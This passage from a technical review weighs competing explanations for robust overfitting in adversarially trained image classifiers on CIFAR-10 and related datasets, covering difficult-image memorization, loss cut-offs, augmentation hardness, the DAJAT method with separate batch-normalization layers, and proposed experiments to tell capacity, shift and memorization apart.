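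Lee and colleagues found the same timing. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy started to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed.

However, timing alone is weak evidence that hard images cause robust overfitting. The network already fits the easy images by the time overfitting begins, so any further drop in training loss must come mostly from the hard ones, whether or not they do harm.

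In another experiment, Lee and colleagues intervened directly by changing the training set partway through. They trained a network on the 10,000 most difficult images and 10,000 random ones until the learning rate dropped. After that, robust accuracy on test images fell if they continued with all 20,000 images or only the difficult ones, and rose if they continued with only the random ones. Halving the training set would normally make overfitting worse, so this is good evidence that the difficult images were responsible. The rise is a little surprising, though, because Liu and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained on random images from the start.

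### Removing difficult images from the full training set

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points in Lee and colleagues' runs but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.27%. Each removal cut the training set by a fifth, so its size can't explain why the effects differed.

They also tested whether the network learns anything useful from the labels of difficult images. They gave the 5,000 most difficult images random labels, or removed them, from the start of training. These are the results at the end of training:

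| The 5,000 most difficult images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with their own labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Kept with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the true labels of these images with random ones lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, but clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, by contrast, kept lowering robust accuracy throughout training.

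The table also shows that removing difficult images doesn't stop robust overfitting. The baseline ends training 5.7 points below its best checkpoint, which Lee and colleagues report elsewhere as 51.80%. Without the 5,000 most difficult images, the final figure is still 3.0 points below that peak. This suggests that about half of the decline remains, though the comparison is rough because the runs may differ in length. Yu and colleagues may have seen something similar when they left out large-loss images and still found clear overfitting.

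### Memorization

Lee and colleagues base their argument about memorization on the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these was close to 100% for a network that had trained on them and close to 0% for one that hadn't. A network that had never seen the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them.

Lee and colleagues' selection method partly guarantees this contrast. They chose images that a network kept getting wrong even while training on them, so a network that has never seen them is bound to do badly. Some of these images are ambiguous or mislabeled, which would also explain why accuracy is below 10%. The near-perfect score after training is more informative because it shows that the network can eventually fit even these images under attack.

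Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that networks have enough capacity to memorize attacked training images. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing individual images. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its attacked training images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable.

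Dong and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from memorizing labels that claim too much certainty. An image near the boundary between cats and dogs can cross it under attack, yet its label still demands full confidence in "cat". They give two pieces of evidence:

- Robust overfitting doesn't occur when the attack budget is small and the labels remain appropriate for the attacked images.
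- The same images have a high loss in separate training runs. The rank correlation (Kendall's) between two runs was 0.85, which means that about 92% of all pairs of images came in the same order in both.

The first observation led Yu and colleagues to suspect small-loss images, so we can't use it to decide between the two views. The second shows that difficulty is a stable property of the data, but not that it causes overfitting.

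Dong and colleagues also tested co-teaching, which resembles removing large-loss images. Two networks train together, and each selects the images the other trains on, to filter out bad labels. On a ResNet-18, this reduced the late decline under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.1 and raised the best checkpoint from 47.74% to 49.60%. Under PGD-10, the decline also nearly vanished, but the best checkpoint fell from 52.64% to 51.27%.

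This result conflicts with the finding that overfitting remains without large-loss images. However, co-teaching doesn't exactly replicate Yu and colleagues' experiment. Besides changing which images are used, it adds a second network that can catch mistakes a single network would repeat.

### Are they the same images at different times?

The studies' findings may be compatible if the small-loss images that cause robust overfitting late in training are difficult images that the network has just memorized. This is an inference, since the studies don't compare the two sets of images.

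These invented losses for two images show how both descriptions could be true:

| Image | Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–150 | Epochs 151–200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a truck | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous cat | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The cat is a difficult image by its average loss, but its loss at epoch 200 is small, like the truck's. Liu and colleagues' difficulty score would separate the two images, but a cut-off on the current loss wouldn't.

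The timing fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues trace most of the overfitting to images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped, which is when Lee and colleagues saw the network start to fit difficult images. This explanation also fits better than the suggestion that training loss falls mainly because the network has become too robust for the attack. In that case, robust accuracy on test images should rise as well, but it falls.

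Yu and colleagues left an image out of training only while its loss was below the cut-off, so it could return if its loss rose again. Even a difficult image therefore dropped out before the network could memorize it fully. This would prevent overfitting whichever images caused it, so the experiment is better evidence that very close fitting causes overfitting than that easy images do.

Easy images that are left out only temporarily are still available when the network starts to forget them. This may be why leaving them out did no harm, whereas Lee and colleagues lost two points when they removed easy images permanently.

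Experiments that combined the remedies also suggest that the two sides are treating the same problem. Dong and colleagues' remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalizes departures from it, so the network can't suddenly become confident about a difficult image. Hameed and Buesser combined it with the weight-perturbation form of MLCAT, which raises the loss on small-loss images. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on a ResNet-18, from the best checkpoint to the last:

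| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.04% → 42.64% | 25.05% → 19.97% | 45.59% → 39.97% |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.99% → 48.95% | 26.19% → 25.10% | 45.81% → 39.65% |
| MLCAT | 50.43% → 49.96% | 27.14% → 26.48% | 51.60% → 49.20% |
| Both | 50.67% → 50.46% | 27.08% → 26.58% | 51.57% → 49.89% |

If the remedies worked on separate causes, their gains should partly add up. The combination is at most 0.7 points better than MLCAT alone, but MLCAT had already removed most of the decline, so there was little left for a second remedy to gain.

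Temporal ensembling had no effect on SVHN, which Hameed and Buesser attribute to the network fitting SVHN very early, before the penalty takes effect. Dong and colleagues used a lower learning rate on SVHN, and the method raised the best checkpoint from 46.61% to 51.44% and almost removed the decline. Both results are consistent with the reconciliation, because a remedy for memorization would have to start before the network has memorized the images.

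### What the reconciliation doesn't explain

Yu and colleagues found that leaving out large-loss images at epoch 100 made little difference to overfitting. If difficult images cause overfitting once the network memorizes them, this should have helped, because the network was about to memorize the large-loss images.

Their cut-offs may have been part of the reason. Excluding only the images with the highest loss would leave many moderately difficult ones for the network to memorize. PreAct ResNet-18 may never fit the most difficult images, since it still misclassified about 8,000 of its 50,000 training images under attack at the end of Wu and colleagues' runs. The images it newly memorizes may be moderately difficult ones that it can only just fit.

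A larger network can fit nearly everything, so removing the hardest images should help it more, as Lee and colleagues found with Wide ResNet-28-10. But Yu and colleagues saw no clear benefit on Wide ResNet-34-10 either, so differences in capacity can't fully explain the conflicting results.

### How to test it

Researchers could first measure the overlap between two lists of images. The first would contain the images whose loss was above 1.5 at epoch 100 and below 1.5 at epoch 200 in an ordinary training run. The second would contain the 10,000 hardest images from a separate run. If the lists were unrelated, about 20% of the first would also appear in the second.

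An overlap above 20% wouldn't be enough, because the first list already excludes images that were easy by epoch 100. The list might still contain images that the network learned to recognize slowly rather than memorized. To separate learning from memorization, researchers would need to know how well a network does on each image without training on it. Lee and colleagues describe such a score, the accuracy on an image when the training set includes it minus the accuracy when it doesn't, but say that calculating it image by image would take too many training runs. Researchers could use fewer runs by training ten networks, each without a different tenth of the data, which would give one held-out result for every image.

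If the reconciliation is right, the network should misclassify most images on the first list under attack when they are held out of training. Removing these misclassified images at epoch 100 should then reduce the late decline in accuracy under AutoAttack more than removing an equal number that the network classifies correctly. If the network classifies most of the list correctly under attack, it has learned something general from those images, which would strengthen Yu and colleagues' explanation.

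### Why hard augmentation reduces overfitting

In Li and Spratling's experiments, harder augmentation mostly reduced robust overfitting. If difficult images caused robust overfitting, making every image more difficult should have made it worse.

A difficult image probably contributes to robust overfitting only once the network fits it. Li and colleagues argue that harder augmentation reduces overfitting because it makes the training data harder to fit. With such augmentation, an ambiguous cat image that the network would otherwise have memorized by epoch 150 may keep a high loss until the end of training. This is also consistent with Yu and colleagues' view, since fewer images would reach a small loss.

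Augmentation could prevent memorization by varying the images. Suppose the network recognizes the ambiguous cat by a bright spot in one corner. If random crops often remove that corner, the spot is no longer a reliable clue. However, Dong and colleagues found that common ways to reduce overfitting, including augmentation, had little effect on whether a network trained with TRADES could memorize random labels. Augmentation may therefore mainly delay memorization. Consistent with this, robust overfitting returned when Li and colleagues doubled the training time for their own method, AROID.

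Li and Spratling reduced overfitting even with crops and Cutout patches that stayed in one place throughout training. Variety also can't easily explain this result, because each image had only one augmented version, no matter how hard the augmentation was. One possible explanation is that fitting both the original images and their altered versions uses up capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorize. Another is that a fixed patch permanently hides some details that the network could memorize. An 18×18-pixel patch, for example, covers 32% of a CIFAR-10 image.

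However, the experiment didn't remove variety completely. The network saw the original image half the time, so it trained on two versions of each image. The two are nearly identical with a 3-pixel patch but differ a lot with an 18-pixel patch, when details in the hidden area are useful only half the time. Making the images harder therefore also made the two versions less alike, even though their number stayed the same.

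A cleaner experiment would apply the fixed patch to every image every time, so that each image had only one version. If overfitting still shrank as the patch grew, hardness would be reducing it without variety. Researchers could also track the loss on each of Liu and colleagues' ten groups during these runs. If hard augmentation works by preventing memorization, the loss on the most difficult groups should stay high late in training.

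## Why samples that are too hard do damage

Harder augmentation usually reduces robust overfitting, but beyond some point it lowers both clean and robust accuracy. One explanation is capacity: the network can't fit the augmented images. Another is shift: the augmented images lie too far from the test images, so what the network learns doesn't carry over. The last is memorization, in which the network fits hard images through details that don't help on new ones. In their simplest forms, the explanations make different predictions:

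| | Capacity | Shift | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on the augmented training images | Low | High | High |
| Robust accuracy on new images with the same augmentation | Low | High | Low |
| Damage in a wider network | Smaller | About the same | Larger |
| Damage when augmentation changes every epoch | About the same | About the same | Smaller |
| Damage when hard and easy images have separate normalization layers | About the same | Much smaller | About the same |

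### How the best hardness depends on the network

Li and Spratling favor model capacity as the explanation. The Cutout patch that worked best in their runs covered 6% of the image on the thin Wide ResNet-34-1 and 39% on PreAct ResNet-18. AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy at the best checkpoint on the thin network and raised it on PreAct ResNet-18.

These networks differ in more than capacity. PreAct ResNet-18 has about 24 times as many parameters but only about half the depth. It also overfits far more with plain crops, so augmentation has more to correct. Wide ResNet-34-10 is a better match for the thin network because it has the same depth and differs only in width. Li and colleagues trained it with the same two augmentation recipes and the same training schedule. These are the changes from plain flips and crops, in percentage points at the best checkpoint:

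| Network | Parameters | AutoAugment, clean / AutoAttack | TrivialAugment, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-1 | 0.47 million | −3.8 / −2.5 | −5.2 / −3.1 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | +0.9 / +0.9 | −0.8 / +0.6 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | +1.9 / +2.3 | +1.5 / +1.6 |

Both augmentations harm the thin network and help the wide one. This is what we would expect if limited capacity causes the damage. If memorization caused it, we would expect the reverse, since a wider network can memorize more. The thin network's drop in robust accuracy under AutoAugment is probably overstated, because the checkpoint selected using PGD was a poor one. At the end of training, the drop is only 0.6 points, but clean accuracy is still four points lower, so AutoAugment does harm the thin network.

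The benefit of harder augmentation also depends on how much overfitting is left to remove. On PreAct ResNet-18, the strong version of IDBH has a small lead over the weak one at the best checkpoint, but loses it when both use weight averaging, even though the network's capacity is the same. Averaging probably gives some of the same benefit as harder augmentation, leaving less to gain from hardness, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

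Li and colleagues' settings for AROID also suggest that wider networks can handle harder images. On CIFAR-10, the weight of the penalty for moving images away from the originals was 0.3 for PreAct ResNet-18, but fell to 0.1 during training for Wide ResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100, the weight was 0.2 for the PreAct ResNet and reached 0.01 by the end of training for the Wide ResNet. The weight for the vision transformer ViT-B/4 was 0.4 throughout, so the pattern holds better for width within a family of networks than across designs.

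### The case for shift

Addepalli, Jain and Babu make the case for shift in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. They treat augmented images as one domain and test images as another, and apply a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

$$e_{\text{test}}(f) \;\le\; e_{\text{aug}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\text{aug}, \text{test}) + e_{\text{joint}}$$

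Here e_test and e_aug are the network's errors on test images and on augmented images, d is the distance between the two kinds of image, and e_joint is the lowest total error that a single network of this design could reach on both kinds. More diversity lowers e_aug by reducing overfitting, while harder augmentation raises d. The bound also depends on the network's capacity, because a small network has a high e_aug and a high e_joint.

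The bound only limits how large the test error can be, so a greater distance does not necessarily raise the error. Addepalli and colleagues call their argument a conjecture. They add that attacks make the shift worse, because an attack works on pixels, and changes in color or contrast alter pixels a lot even when the object looks the same.

To measure this, they calculated the FID between augmented and original images, before and after an attack:

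| Augmentation | FID, unattacked images | FID, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 24.02 | 33.41 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 |

AutoAugment moves images further than cropping does, but the attack adds 9.4 to the distance for crops and only 6.1 for AutoAugment. So these figures don't support the claim that attacks widen the shift more for complex augmentation.

Their training results are better evidence. They tested networks on ordinary test images and on test images altered by AutoAugment, using GAMA, a 100-step attack whose results are usually within about half a point of AutoAttack's. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under GAMA:

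| Network | Training augmentation | Ordinary test images | AutoAugmented test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Flips and crops | 82.41 / 50.00 | 63.79 / 37.07 |
| | AutoAugment | 82.54 / 48.11 | 76.40 / 43.22 |
| | Half of each batch with each | 81.15 / 50.01 | 70.89 / 40.93 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Flips and crops | 86.71 / 55.58 | 68.24 / 40.83 |
| | AutoAugment | 86.80 / 53.99 | 82.64 / 48.98 |
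| | Half of each batch with each | 86.52 / 54.15 | 75.90 / 45.56 |

AutoAugment lowers robust accuracy by 1.9 points on the small network and 1.6 on the wide one but leaves clean accuracy unchanged. If the networks lacked capacity, clean accuracy should have fallen first and the wide network should have suffered much less. Distribution shift fits this pattern better. Alternatively, AutoAugment may have had little overfitting left to reduce, since this training method includes weight perturbation and leaves almost no robust overfitting. Under plain adversarial training, AutoAugment raised the same wide network's robust accuracy by 2.3 points.

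One comparison in the table is evidence against distribution shift as the explanation. The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment is more robust on ordinary test images (48.11%) than on new AutoAugmented ones (43.22%), although the AutoAugmented images are more like its training images. The wide network shows the same gap. The AutoAugmented images are evidently harder in themselves, by enough to outweigh any robustness lost to the shift on ordinary images.

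The same experiments give the hardness of AutoAugment for each network. A ResNet-18 trained with no augmentation drops from 43.64% to 18.50% on AutoAugmented test images, a hardness ratio of 2.4. For Wide ResNet-34-10, the ratio is 1.8. When the reference networks are trained on flips and crops, the ratio is about 1.35 for both. Much of the measured hardness, and all of the difference between the two networks, therefore comes from unfamiliarity that training on flips and crops can remove, so the ratio doesn't separate shift from difficulty.

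### How DAJAT works

The method that Addepalli and colleagues propose, DAJAT (diverse augmentation based joint adversarial training), trains on easy and hard versions of each image together. It keeps two copies of every batch normalization layer, which transforms a feature g as follows:

$$\hat{g} = \gamma\, \frac{g - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the batch, and the network learns the scale γ and the offset β. All the convolutional filters are shared, so on Wide ResNet-34-10 the second copy adds only 0.05% to the number of parameters. Each training step works like this:

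1. DAJAT makes one simple version of every image, with a flip and a crop, and usually two complex versions, with AutoAugment followed by a flip and a crop.
2. It attacks each version separately.
3. It sends the simple versions through one set of normalization layers and the complex versions through the other.
4. It averages the TRADES loss over the versions and adds a penalty for disagreement between the predictions on the unattacked versions.
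5. It updates the network with adversarial weight perturbation, using only the simple versions to choose the shift in the weights.

At test time, the network uses only the layers for simple images, so it runs as fast as an ordinary network.

The penalty in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With T complex versions and predictions p₀ to p_T, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{k=0}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T} p_k$$

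KL measures how far each prediction is from the average prediction M. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the simple version and 50% on a complex one. The average is 70%, and the penalty is about 0.10. The penalty falls to 0 when the predictions agree. It is meant to let the simple version guide learning on the complex ones.

Attacking three versions of each image would normally triple the computation, so DAJAT uses two attack steps instead of ten. An attack this weak can cause gradient masking, where the network's gradients become useless to the attack but the network doesn't become robust. To prevent this, DAJAT raises the attack budget steadily from 0 to 8/255 while the learning rate falls. Without the complex versions, a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with two steps at a fixed budget fell from 54.76% at its best checkpoint to 44.87% at its last.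 With the rising budget, it ended at 55.58%. The complete method takes slightly less time per epoch than ten-step TRADES with weight perturbation.

### Results

This table compares DAJAT with ten-step TRADES, where both use weight perturbation and weight averaging. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy:

| Dataset and network | TRADES | DAJAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41 / 49.67 | 85.99 / 51.48 |
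| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.10 / 55.87 | 88.90 / 56.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88 / 25.52 | 66.84 / 27.32 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 62.73 / 29.59 | 68.74 / 31.30 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.03 / 56.89 | 86.01 / 62.31 |

The gains in clean accuracy are unusually large, at 3.8 to 7.0 points. It is unclear whether larger networks gain more. On CIFAR-100, doubling the width of Wide ResNet-34-10 raised the gain in robust accuracy from 1.7 to 2.7 points, but on CIFAR-10 the wide network gained less than ResNet-18.

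With longer training and up to five attack steps, DAJAT reached 52.50% on ResNet-18 and 57.81% on Wide ResNet-34-10. IDBH with weight averaging and weight perturbation does about as well on networks of the same size, using one set of normalization layers. So separate layers aren't necessary for this level of robustness if the hardness is tuned. DAJAT's advantage is that it can use an off-the-shelf policy such as AutoAugment without this tuning.

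### Do separate layers remove the harm?

If hard images stop doing damage once they have their own normalization layers, hardness alone can't be the cause. The ablations on ResNet-18 appear to support this:

| Versions of each image | Clean accuracy | GAMA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One simple | 82.41% | 50.00% |
| Two simple | 83.93% | 49.88% |
| Two complex | 84.68% | 49.71% |
| One simple, one complex | 85.60% | 51.27% |
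| One simple, three complex | 86.67% | 51.81% |
| The same four, no Jensen–Shannon penalty | 85.31% | 51.67% |
| The same four, shared normalization | 86.68% | 43.57% |
| The same four, shared normalization, no penalty | 75.64% | 4.20% |

Sharing the normalization layers lowers robust accuracy by eight points, or by 3.4 points on Wide ResNet-34-10 with two complex versions. The penalty term prevents a near-total collapse when the layers are shared, but hardly affects robust accuracy when they are separate.

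However, the collapse doesn't look like damage from excessive hardness, which lowers both clean and robust accuracy. With the penalty in place, clean accuracy stays the same. Robust accuracy, at 43.57%, is also well below the 48.11% from training on AutoAugment alone. A greater shift can't explain this further drop, because adding simple images brings the training set closer to the test images. Half-and-half batches in shared layers reached 50.01% on the same network when each image appeared in only one version, so the cause must be something about training on several versions at once through shared layers.

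The control with two simple versions raises another doubt. Addepalli and colleagues report 49.88% for it, but 51.30% in a separate comparison of augmentations, and they don't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, a complex version adds no more robust accuracy than a second simple version does, although it raises clean accuracy by more than a point. If the higher figure came from using separate layers, those layers helped even when there was no shift to correct.

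DAJAT makes many augmentations that do harm alone safe to use. RandAugment alone gave 44.66% accuracy under the GAMA attack, but 51.01% when DAJAT combined it with a simple version. Changing the brightness gave 46.42% alone and 50.94% in DAJAT. DAJAT adds the simple version and the separate layers together, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

Earlier work also shows that the success of separate normalization layers doesn't necessarily mean a large shift. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) used separate layers for unattacked and attacked images because their means and variances were very different. But *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that the two kinds of images could share means and variances as long as they had separate scales and offsets.

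Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two parts on a ResNet-18 that trained on both unattacked and attacked images:

| Normalization | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All shared | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Separate means and variances | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Separate scales and offsets | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| All separate | 51.33% | 46.19% |

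Zhang and colleagues also found that the earlier comparison exaggerated the shift between clean and attacked images because it used different scales and offsets for each. When the scales and offsets were the same, attacked images were no further from clean ones than images with random noise of the same size. They conclude that separate layers help because the network has two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness.

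DAJAT attacks both the simple and the complex versions of an image, so it doesn't have the same two tasks, but its batch-normalization layers behave similarly. On Wide ResNet-34-10, GAMA accuracy was 56.91% when only the means and variances were separate, 57.01% when only the scales and offsets were, and 57.22% when both were. Either part is enough to let shared filters compute two different functions. These functions differ a lot, since using the layers for complex images at test time lowered accuracy to 44.45%.

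This is also why DAJAT's results can't show whether shift or capacity causes the damage. With separate layers, the function for simple images no longer has to work on AutoAugmented ones, which is easier for a network of limited size. In terms of the bound, the layers could help by making e_joint matter less as well as by offsetting the distance d. The ablations support the narrower conclusion that a network can train on very hard images without losing robustness if it also trains on easy ones and can process the two differently.

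### What memorization predicts

If memorization were the cause of the damage, augmentation that changes every epoch should do much less harm than equally hard augmentation that stays fixed, because fewer details recur for the network to memorize. In Li and Spratling's runs, Cutout patches that moved worked better than fixed ones. Random crops don't remove every recurring detail, though, because most crops still include an odd texture in the middle of an image.

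Memorization should also cause damage late in training, as the network comes to fit the hard images, leaving a large gap in robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the last. The thin network doesn't follow this pattern. With TrivialAugment, its robust accuracy fell by only 0.1 points between these checkpoints, but it was below the baseline's at both. Its clean accuracy was already five points below the baseline's at the best checkpoint.

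The kind of memorization that Lee and colleagues describe therefore better explains what goes wrong when augmentation is too weak, or when the training set contains the same hard images throughout training. When augmentation is too hard and keeps changing, the evidence from networks of different widths favors limited capacity as the explanation. Shift may add to the damage, particularly where robust accuracy falls but clean accuracy doesn't.

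### An experiment to separate them

The width comparison combines two studies and changes hardness and diversity together. A cleaner experiment would train Wide ResNet-34 at widths of 1, 2, 4 and 10, with the same data, attack and schedule:

1. Each training step uses two versions of every image, a plain crop and the same crop with a Cutout patch 8, 16 or 24 pixels wide. The largest patch is wider than the best one for PreAct ResNet-18, so it should be too hard for at least the smaller networks.
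2. The patch moves every epoch among 81 positions at every size. This is as many as a 24-pixel patch has, so diversity stays constant while hardness rises.
3. Every combination runs once with shared normalization and once with separate layers, and the test always uses the layers for plain crops.
4. A control uses two plain crops, again with shared and separate layers, to measure what the layers do when there is no shift.
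5. Another set of runs with shared layers gives each image one patch position for the whole of training, to test memorization.

This makes 44 settings, or 132 runs if each setting is run three times. Researchers should leave out the Jensen–Shannon penalty, weight averaging and weight perturbation, since each could hide the damage. They should measure clean and AutoAttack accuracy on ordinary test images, and robust accuracy on both the patched training images and new patched images.

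If capacity is the cause, the patch size at which both accuracies start to fall should rise with width, and the thin network should do badly even on its patched training images. If shift is the cause, that patch size should be about the same at every width, and separate layers should remove the damage, helping more than they do in the control. If memorization is the cause, accuracy should be high on patched training images but low on new ones, and the loss with fixed patches should grow with width.

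Separate layers might also help the thin network a lot and the wide one hardly at all. That would mean capacity and shift act together, and the damage occurs when a network is too small to handle both hard and ordinary images with one function.
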